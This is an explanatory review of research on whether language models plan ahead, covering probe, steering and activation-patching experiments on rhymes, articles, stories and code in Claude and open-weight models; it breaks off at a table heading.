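*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) included the text-only baseline that the work on whole responses had lacked. The researchers gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the same prompt, "Write a long story", and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 important events, nearly 12 per story, and labelled each according to whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of three human readers accepted 92 per cent of the events.

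At the end of each event, the researchers used linear probes to predict the labels of later events from the hidden state. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when the events the probe ranks as most likely to have a label do have it. Guessing the same value for every event scores about the proportion of events with that label. For the text-only comparison, they converted the story so far into vectors with a Google embedding model and trained the same kind of linear predictor on them. They tried two ways of doing this, and the table shows the better result for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

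| Model | Constant guess | Text only | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The probes did significantly better than a constant guess for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma, although very few stories were long enough to test the furthest events. They had a clear advantage over the text-only predictors only for the next event, and for that event the text alone accounted for 57 to 81 per cent of the improvement over guessing. A reader can see from the text, without access to the network, that an unresolved quarrel makes a change between characters more likely at some point. Jung and colleagues note that a better text-only predictor might close the remaining gap.

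They also tried to influence the stories. At every step while the model wrote, they changed its hidden state by adding the direction that the probe used to predict a change between characters. In OLMo, at one of the higher strengths, this raised the average share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. Stronger steering had larger effects but damaged some stories, and 7 in 100 contained no events at all.

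The same procedure failed in Gemma, although Gemma had the best probe scores. At higher strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of these events, and much of the text became incoherent. A different layer or method might have worked better, but the result shows that a direction can be good for predicting what a model will write without controlling it effectively. The success in OLMo doesn't establish that the model plans either, because the researchers pushed it towards relationships between characters at every token. That could change the story even if the hidden state at the end of an event normally had no influence on the next one.

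### How far ahead the studies reach

| Study | Model | Target | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Tokens two to four ahead | Over 48% correct at best | Bigram model: 20%, two ahead only |
| Samragh and colleagues | Tulu3, 8 billion, with extra training | Eight tokens after the next one | On average, 0.9 to 4.4 correct in a row | No text-only baseline |
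| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small models trained for the tasks | Later output steps | Falls to a fifth after ten tokens of grammar; stays high on paths | Other steps in the same task |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Next paragraph; outline of the response | Similar to seeing 5–10 tokens; weak for outlines | Model without the preceding text |
| Dong and colleagues | Chat models, up to 72 billion | Six properties of the response | Above chance | Chance |
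| Jung and colleagues | Four models, 24 to 32 billion | Types of later events | At least four events ahead; one event ahead | Constant guess; text-only predictors |

These spans measure different things, and a probe can reach further simply because its target is vaguer. Predicting a token means choosing among tens of thousands of possibilities, while predicting an event's labels means answering three yes-or-no questions. In the October 2026 study, four events cover about a third of a typical story, but a probe could predict their types from hidden states that contain no information about the words or even the plot.

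Results vary by task even when the model and method stay the same. Tulu3 could fill in several tokens of code but rarely more than one or two in factual answers, and the small models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied retained information for longer on path-finding tasks. Model size may matter too. Dong and colleagues found that predictions were better for larger models, but only within the same model family. Without a text-only baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from looking further ahead, since larger models may also write responses that are easier to predict from the prompt.

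The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these. In the story experiment, changing the baseline from a constant guess to a predictor that read the text reduced the span from at least four events to one, with the same models, stories and probes. Most of the other studies have no comparable test, so their longer spans could also shrink against a baseline that reads the text.

A computational horizon includes only the information that the model uses, so even a span that passed this test would not be one. To measure the horizon, researchers have to change a representation of later text and see whether the model writes something different.

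## Changing a planned rhyme inside Claude models

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model chose the most probable token at each step and added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The last word of the second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a carrot, so there are few options, but the six words before "rabbit" are almost entirely free. Researchers can therefore guess the likely last words, look for them inside the model before it writes the second line, and check whether they influence the earlier words in that line. If each word is one token, "rabbit" is the seventh token after the line break.

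A model could write this couplet in two ways. An improviser would write "His hunger was like a starving" with no ending in mind, then look for a word that both rhymes and fits. A planner would have "rabbit", or a few candidates, ready at the line break and write a line that leads up to it. Both could produce exactly the same couplet, so the researchers have to change the candidates at the line break and see what the model writes:

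| What the model normally does | Last word after the change | Words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvises | Same | Same |
| Plans forward only | New | Same |
| Plans forward and backward | New | Change to suit the new ending |

### How steering works

To change a candidate, researchers need a vector that represents it. Suppose v represents "rabbit" in the hidden states of one layer. Steering replaces the hidden state h at a chosen position with

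h + αv

and lets the model continue. A positive α adds "rabbit" and a negative α suppresses it. The prompt and the network stay the same, so at temperature zero any difference in the output must come from the change.

Suppression and injection provide different evidence. If suppressing the model's representation of "rabbit" keeps the line from ending in that word, the model was relying on that representation. Injecting "green" and getting a line that ends in "green" shows that the model can use such a representation, but it might never form one on its own.

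The position of the change also matters. If researchers add the "green" vector at every token, as Jung and colleagues did with their story direction, it still acts directly on the model when it chooses the last word. If they add it only at the line break, it can affect the last word only through the keys and values stored for the line break, or through words it has already caused the model to write.

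### "Rabbit" at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team ran this experiment. According to Anthropic, they had guessed that two parallel paths would meet at the last word, one ensuring that it rhymed and the other that it made sense.

The researchers first needed to find the vectors. They trained a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for Claude that imitates its feedforward networks using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. They then worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to see which features had contributed to it, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.

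In the graph, features at "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The "rabbit" features later helped lead the model to end that line with "rabbit". Other features represented parts of possible endings, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by steering Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit", the other candidate. When they injected "green", using a feature they had found in another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The "green" result is hard to explain if Claude improvises, because it would then choose a word at the end of the line to rhyme with "grab it", which "green"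 doesn't.

The researchers also tried the change at other positions, one token at a time. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and measured the probability of a different last word. The change had an effect only at the line break, the only place where the planning features were active. If injecting "green" simply made Claude more likely to write it soon afterwards, it should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line. Claude therefore plans the rhyme at the line break in this couplet.

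### The words before the rhyme

These results establish forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues traced what led Claude to write "like", three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features had contributed to this choice by activating features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison naturally connects a man's hunger to a rabbit. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed this part of the line to suit "habit".

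The researchers then let Claude rewrite the whole line after each intervention, drawing 500 samples per experiment, and found that it restructured the sentence to reach the new ending. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Claude originally continued it with "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers injected "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they injected "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both new lines lead naturally to their last word.

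The examples with "green" suggest that the vector does more than give the line a topic, with related words then happening to come last. "Green" usually comes before a noun, so a line about green things would not normally end with it. In three of the four examples in the paper, Claude ended the line with "green" by joining it to another adjective, as in "vibrant and green".

The 70 per cent figure measures only how often the line ended as intended. The paper gives no figure for how often the earlier words led up to that ending, and some lines do so better than others. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the new line was "who tried to be helpful and green", which could have ended with any adjective just as well. One of the paper's examples of success with "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

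The figure also doesn't measure how often Claude plans by itself, because the researchers supplied the ending. They found features for Claude's own planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the word Claude was planning. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so it shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes but not what proportion.

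Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". This selection matters little for the claim that a model can plan, but it greatly weakens any claim about ordinary writing. Even randomly chosen examples of verse would be a poor guide to ordinary writing.

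The replacement model also reproduces Claude's computation imperfectly. It copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, so the graph can trace "rabbit" from the line break to the end of the line but can't show why the later positions attend to the line break.

### The same couplet in a larger Claude model

Anthropic has since repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 using a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a vector. The description earns a higher reward when the vector matches the original hidden state more closely.

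At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a comic verse that would probably end in "rabbit" or "habit". These descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the team tested this one by editing it. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", converted both versions into vectors and subtracted the original from the edited one. The difference, Δ, gave them a direction for steering:

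h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The team scaled Δ to the same length as the hidden state h, so α sets the size of the change relative to h. They made this change only at the line break.

When α was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". Its most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This mix of endings fits the idea that the model holds several weighted candidates at the line break and has not yet settled on one.

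Steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have changed the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that their reconstructed vectors may be inaccurate. The experiment supports forward planning in a second Claude model. It adds less evidence of backward planning, because "mouse" can follow "His hunger was like a" as easily as "rabbit" can.

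### The Jacobian lens

Training 30 million features takes a lot of compute, and so does training extra copies of a model. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs less compute, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026). The lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

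Let h_ℓ,t be the hidden state after layer ℓ at position t, and let h_final,t′ be the last layer's hidden state at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. A small change to h_ℓ,t will change h_final,t′ slightly. The Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, is a table of numbers that gives the size of this effect for every pair of entries in the two vectors. The lens uses its average, written E:

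J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. In any one text, the Jacobian also reflects what the model happens to be doing there, and averaging leaves the effects that hold across many contexts. To read a hidden state, they calculate:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying the hidden state by J_ℓ estimates what it contributes to the last layer at the current and later token positions. The remaining operations are the model's usual output step, in which norm rescales the vector, W_U produces token scores, and softmax converts those scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

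Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly long before the model writes it. But the ranking doesn't show when the word will appear, or whether it will, because the average combines all those positions. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the model's output step directly to the hidden state. On a set of rhyming prompts, the J-lens found the planned word substantially more reliably than the logit lens did.

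The lens also supplies one vector per token at each layer, which researchers can use to swap two words. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "fight" and "light". The researchers calculate how much of each the hidden state contains, c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchange the two amounts, an operation written σ:

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, if a hidden state contained 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light", the swap would subtract 4 units of the "fight" vector and add 4 units of the "light" vector. The rest of the hidden state would stay the same.

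### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "light".

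The accountant example showed why this kind of result is needed. The model wrote "morning" before "light", so a representation of the later word influenced the earlier one. Both endings rhyme with "night", and "light" is a natural one, so the swap was less demanding than forcing the model to end a line in "green".

The paper reports this swap for only one couplet. The researchers also made the swap at every token position, not just at the line break, so the "light" vector was present when the model chose "morning". The experiment therefore can't show that a plan formed at the line break would have been enough.

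The vector might also have promoted "morning" directly, because "morning" and "light" often occur together, without the model working out what should come before "light". Gurnee and colleagues considered a similar problem for factual questions. Sonnet answered 8 when asked for "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", but 6 after they swapped "spider" for "ant". If the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some "6", swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should have taken effect at the same depth in the network. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, so the model seems to have used the animal to work out the answer. They did not report this check for the couplet.

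They also tested many more factual questions than couplets. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, swaps between countries worked 42 times out of 48, but swaps between number words never worked at normal strength. A failed swap is weak evidence that a model had no plan, because the model may have represented the plan in a way the lens does not detect.

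### Continuations that don't change

The same paper contains evidence that much fluent writing does not need the representations the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question. In a separate experiment, they gave it text with lines of a fixed width and swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties. The effect depended on the task:

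| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Give the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text at the same line width | Usual line break | Usual line break |

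The same pattern held across eight passages in the language test and eleven in the line-width test. The lens showed "Spanish" about as often during continuation as during the other tasks, but the model didn't rely on it during continuation. When the model only had to continue lines of the right width, the lens showed almost no number words. The model still broke the lines correctly, so it must have kept track of the width in some other form.

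These tests don't measure how far ahead the model computes while continuing a text, because "Spanish" and "46" describe the passage rather than upcoming words. The researchers also left the Spanish passage unchanged, so the model could still infer from it which language to use. The results show that a model can write fluently without using a named concept that appears in the lens, but not whether it prepares later words in another form.

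In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. On ordinary documents, the model's choice of next token changed much less at most positions. The removal also had little effect on multiple-choice questions and judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical.

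The modified Sonnet model became much worse at writing sonnets, summarising and translating, falling well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. Its sonnets should get worse if the lens vectors carry planned rhymes, but the vectors also carry themes and other information about the text, so the decline can't be attributed to lost planning alone.

The results suggest that most tokens in fluent prose depend little on what the lens reveals, while a smaller number depend on it heavily. An average over all tokens can hide this smaller group, just as it can hide the value of pre-caching for a rare rhyme. The proportion of such tokens may also be higher than the experiment suggests, because the lens has a vector only for concepts that the vocabulary can express in one token, and its vectors account for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. A plan for a phrase or an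 argument could therefore remain after every word the lens lists is removed.

### When steering creates an unusual state

All these experiments put a network into states that it might never reach by itself. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues pushed it past zero, to a negative multiple of its original value. In a separate experiment on antonyms, they had to inject features for synonyms at six times their usual strength. Changes this large can disrupt computations unrelated to the word in question.

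Disruption could easily explain why "rabbit" disappears, but it doesn't explain well why the model writes a grammatical line ending in the word the researchers injected. A greater concern is that steering may reveal an ability the model seldom uses. A writer who is given a last word can compose a line that leads to it, but this doesn't show that the writer normally starts with the last word. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is therefore better evidence about Claude's normal behaviour than the more dramatic change to "green", because Claude had already represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before anyone intervened.

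The J-lens has a related weakness. Its vectors are averages over many texts, so the vector for "fight" only approximates the model's own representation. A reader can ignore an irrelevant word in a ranked list, but a swap adds the whole vector to the hidden state, including any irrelevant part. Subtracting "fight" may also leave some of the original representation behind. These errors can make a swap fail when a plan exists, or produce an effect that has little to do with the plan.

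More examples would help to settle these doubts. But Anthropic carried out all three studies on its own models and doesn't release their weights, so other researchers can't repeat the interventions on new couplets. They can apply similar methods to models whose weights are public. *What's the Plan?*, which describes the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku as a "prior qualitative study", uses simpler techniques to steer rhymes in many models.

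## Testing for planning in open-weight models

Several groups have looked for planning in open Qwen, Gemma and Llama models since 2025, and their conclusions conflict. One describes planning as universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Another finds no sign that models with up to 2.6 billion parameters use a planned rhyme at the line break.

Rhymes are a complicated first test for planning because the planned word may be eight tokens away, compared with only two in the accountant sentence.

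### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They put a completed example first so that the models would continue with an article and a noun. The correct article was "an" for 105 of the descriptions.

All five models got "a" right more than 80 per cent of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a", so they got every "an" sentence wrong. Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80 per cent. The smaller models could often write the right noun when the researchers supplied the article, but they failed to use that noun to choose the article one token earlier.

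To see how the largest model succeeded, the researchers used transcoders, which serve the same purpose as the replacement model for Claude. In the accountant sentence, the features formed a chain at the word "is":

1. The description activated features for accountants.
2. Those activated features that promote the word "accountant" or its first letters.
3. Those in turn activated features that promote "an".

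The researchers then set the features for the planned noun to zero in sentences the models had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. Multiplying these features by five in sentences the models had got wrong raised the probability of "an" sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

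A simpler mechanism could produce the same result. Each feature adds a vector to the hidden state, and the model's output step scores a token by comparing the hidden state with that token's vector. If the vector added by the "accountant" feature happened to resemble the token vector for "an", boosting the feature would promote "an" directly, without any step from the noun to its article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct effect. The effects became much smaller, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

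Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single word split into several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1", a phrase that is clearly not a single word. The models with 8 billion parameters or more chose "is" every time, while the smaller ones tended to write "there are 1 dog", which has the right number but the wrong verb. Changing the features for "1" changed the probability of "is", though more of this effect was direct than in the article task.

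The reply is convincing. Even if the objection were right, it would matter little to the question of how far ahead the model thinks, because a model that has worked out "accountant" before it writes "an" has computed one token beyond the next, whether or not the two words form a unit. This is the clearest evidence of backward planning in any open model, but it covers only the shortest distance at which such planning is possible.

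The ability doesn't carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model got more than 60 per cent of the "la" sentences right, and the researchers found few features for the planned noun. In Chinese, the noun determines the measure word that follows a number, so "four horses" and "four cows" use different ones. When the researchers swapped the noun features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed as expected in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 52 per cent in the largest. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in their training data.

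### Rhymes in the same models

To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme in about 60 per cent of them and at least matched the vowels in about 80 per cent.

The model's features suggested that it used a different method from Claude's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of having planned the ending when it began this line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active and directed attention back to "stayed". The model then copied features for the vowel and the final "d" into the second line, where they led to "laid". When the researchers boosted the end-of-line features sooner than they would normally appear, every model except the smallest rhymed more than two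 tokens early, and sometimes more than once, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

The researchers also tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and adding those from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then rhymed with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, and in the two largest models they changed more than random sampling would explain.

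Steering can change the words in a line without making them prepare for the new rhyme, so Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the steered line had not made the rhyme easier to reach. They conclude that the models plan forward when writing couplets but show little backward planning.

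In a minority of couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific word near the end of the line, shortly before writing it. For example, it had a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". Boosting features like this in ordinary children's stories sometimes produced suitable phrases, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, led up to it and made sense.

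### The case for universal planning

In *What's the Plan?*, Jim Maar and colleagues reach a much broader conclusion from 23 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They didn't look for individual features. For each of ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing" or "-ight", they collected 85 first lines for couplets and averaged the models' hidden states at the end of the line. To change the rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they added the vector

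s = 1.5 × (average state for "-ight" − average state for "-ing")

They added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and used the layer and position where it worked best. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

All but two of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and those two already rhymed poorly.

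To test for backward planning, the team removed the last word of each second line and had the model complete the line without seeing the first one. For example, the model had to finish "And stood for years, enduring every" without knowing that the first line ended in "brick". If it still wrote "trick", the earlier words must have led towards that ending. All 23 models ended such fragments with the original rhyme more often than with words from the other rhyme groups, which served as the baseline. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

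This seems to contradict the couplet results for Qwen-3, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still retrieve the sound and force a rhyme onto almost any line. Their test could easily miss slight preparation in the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but it may also count words that merely share a topic with the rhyme. A steering vector averaged over lines that end in "night" and "light" could make the next line about darkness, and a line about darkness often ends in "night" anyway.

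The team also steered the models' answers to questions. Each pair of possible answers needed different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". In all 23 models, changing the hidden state at the end of the question shifted both the noun and the article before it. In a smaller experiment, Gemma 3 27B had to say how many keys remained after someone lost 4 out of 7. Steering towards "1" made it write "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers wrote "is" for the model instead of steering it, it never continued with "1", so the steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb.

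Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Their definition is broader than Hanna and Ameisen's, because the early representation only has to encode some property of the later word, such as its sound. They had less success steering the models towards individual words. When they steered at the line break of one couplet to make the models choose between "light" and "night", the probability of either word changed by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

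Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its candidate words, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

### Swapping hidden states at the line break

Ma and Rui studied this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text. The probes did no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than a baseline that used only word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar decline with distance in written reasoning, especially on tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

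The rhyming word in their couplets was also about eight tokens past the line break, but the probes did far better on it than on ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break also did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. This shows that information about the rhyme was available at the line break, but it doesn't show that the models used it.

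To find out, Ma and Rui used activation patching, the method that Jenner and colleagues had applied to chess. For a couplet, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "She felt a sudden sense of fear" and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the same line with "fright" in place of "fear".
3. During the second run, replace the hidden state at one position and layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish the couplet, and check whether it rhymes with "fear" or "fright".

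Steering adds a vector whose size the researcher has to choose. Patching is less likely to push the network into an unnatural state, because it inserts a state the model produced on a similar line. It also transfers everything in that state, even if the researcher doesn't know how the model represents a rhyme.

Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines and sampled 20 completions for each. When they patched one layer at a time, the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. At layer 33 of 62, it redirected 63 per cent of the couplets to the new rhyme, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent. Patching every layer at once gave the same pattern:

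| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The results for separate layers show when Gemma-3-27B copies the rhyme sound to the line break. In early layers, changing the rhyme word was highly effective. Around layer 30, its effect dropped sharply and the effect of changing the line break rose, because the sound had already been copied. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, changing the rhyme word remained effective in every layer.

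Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When only these heads carried the new sound from the rhyme word to the line break, 57 per cent of the couplets took the new rhyme, compared with 63 per cent when Ma and Rui replaced the whole state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Five pairs of lines is a small sample, and the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. But Maar and colleagues had also singled out Gemma 3 27B with a different method and many more couplets, and Ma and Rui got the same result when they used steering instead of patching. So the finding for this model is fairly secure. It is less clear why Gemma needs 27 billion parameters to do this. Size can't be the only cause, because a Llama model with 70 billion doesn't do it at all.

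The experiment provides little evidence about backward planning, because the prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme at the end of that line.

### The correction for small models

Éric Jacopin's work on small models shows that a test at the wrong position can easily look like evidence of planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced the result from Claude. One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. The third line ended in "about", and the fourth was "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around", at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, but only when the change was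 made at the last position, just before the missing word.

The two graphs looked alike because each showed the rhyme depending on a single position. In Claude, that position was the line break, several words before the rhyme. In Jacopin's graph, it was the point at which the model chooses the rhyming word. Adding a feature for "around" there makes the model write "around" next, which requires no planning. In July, Jacopin added a note correcting the claim and reporting that the line break had no causal effect in either model.

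A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model almost nothing to plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up from September, therefore stopped the poem at the end of the third line and steered at that line break, so the models had to write the whole fourth line. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and the original rhyme stayed at the end. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out." The steering was strong enough to control the next word, but it had no lasting effect on the end of the line.

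These features may have been the wrong ones to use. Jacopin selected them because they promote particular words, and a feature that makes the model say "around" immediately may differ from one that represents "around" as the word a line will end with. To avoid this problem, Jacopin also tried patching, which doesn't require choosing features. He paired poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the one from the other poem. Gemma 2 2B then rhymed with the other poem's word in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain. The two states did differ, so the state at the line break contained some information about the word before it, but the model didn't use that information to rhyme.

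The result is limited because Gemma 2 2B rhymed with the third line only 28 per cent of the time even without patching. Llama rhymed too rarely for Jacopin to run the test. Still, patching at the line break failed in the same way in the smaller Gemma 3 models that Ma and Rui studied, some of which rhyme much better. Jacopin says the result limits how far the Claude finding applies but doesn't refute it, since larger models may plan even if these don't.

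### Planning in computer code

Gemma 2 2B may still plan in other kinds of text. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in short Python programs, without deciding in advance how many tokens ahead the model had to plan. They count a feature as a plan for a later token if the feature promotes that token and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between the two, and removes the later token from the output.

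In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The model wrote a sort command containing `key=lambda x: x[1]`, where the 1 selects the second element because Python counts from zero. A feature that promotes "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the 1, and the program failed its test. The 1 normally came eight tokens after the comma, so this would be a much longer plan than the one in the "an accountant" example.

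Another of their examples is less convincing. For a formula that contains the factor (n+2), they trace the plan for the "2" to the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" presumably comes before the instructions mention a tetrahedral number, so the model could not yet have known which formula it would need. Suppressing a feature that promotes "2" may have disrupted the program without removing a plan. The researchers excluded nonsensical outputs, but a disrupted model can also write a sensible but incorrect program.

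Nainani and colleagues applied the method to 60 tasks that the chat version of the model could solve. It classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and was inconclusive for the other 36. The version without chat training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned too, but sometimes for the wrong token. In the formula task, it also had a feature for a minus sign that led to an incorrect formula, and suppressing that feature produced the correct one. They conclude that chat training improves how the model chooses between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

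They also gave the chat version the carrot couplet from the Claude experiments. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the output only when that word was next. In their view, the small model improvised this rhyme, though it plans some of its code.

### Looking back at a cue or storing a plan

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the effect of changing the rhyme word. Suppose a model writes most of the second line without having selected an ending, then attends to "fright" just before the end and outputs "night". If researchers replace the hidden state at "fright" with one for "fear", the model will attend to "fear" instead and may end the line with "appear". Changing the word in the prompt would have the same effect, and that would not be evidence of a plan.

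Steering or patching the rhyme word therefore can't distinguish a model that plans from one that improvises. Both interventions pass a literal test for forward planning, because they show that a hidden state at an early position causes a particular sound to appear several tokens later. But that hidden state only needs to encode the sound of the rhyme word, which is already in the text.

The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound. If changing the model's activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. But it may have stored only the sound, whereas Claude's features represented whole words. Ma and Rui's experiment doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B had chosen a word at the line break, and the attempt to steer it between "light" and "night" only partly worked.

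A model can also use both methods. Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the rhyme word, the line break or both. It rhymed well when it could attend to either one and failed when it could attend to neither. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that read both positions throughout the second line but usually affected the choice of words only near the end of that line. A model like this could start preparing for its rhyme a few words in advance, even though the information had been available since the line began.

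| Study | What the researchers changed | What happened | Planning it supports |
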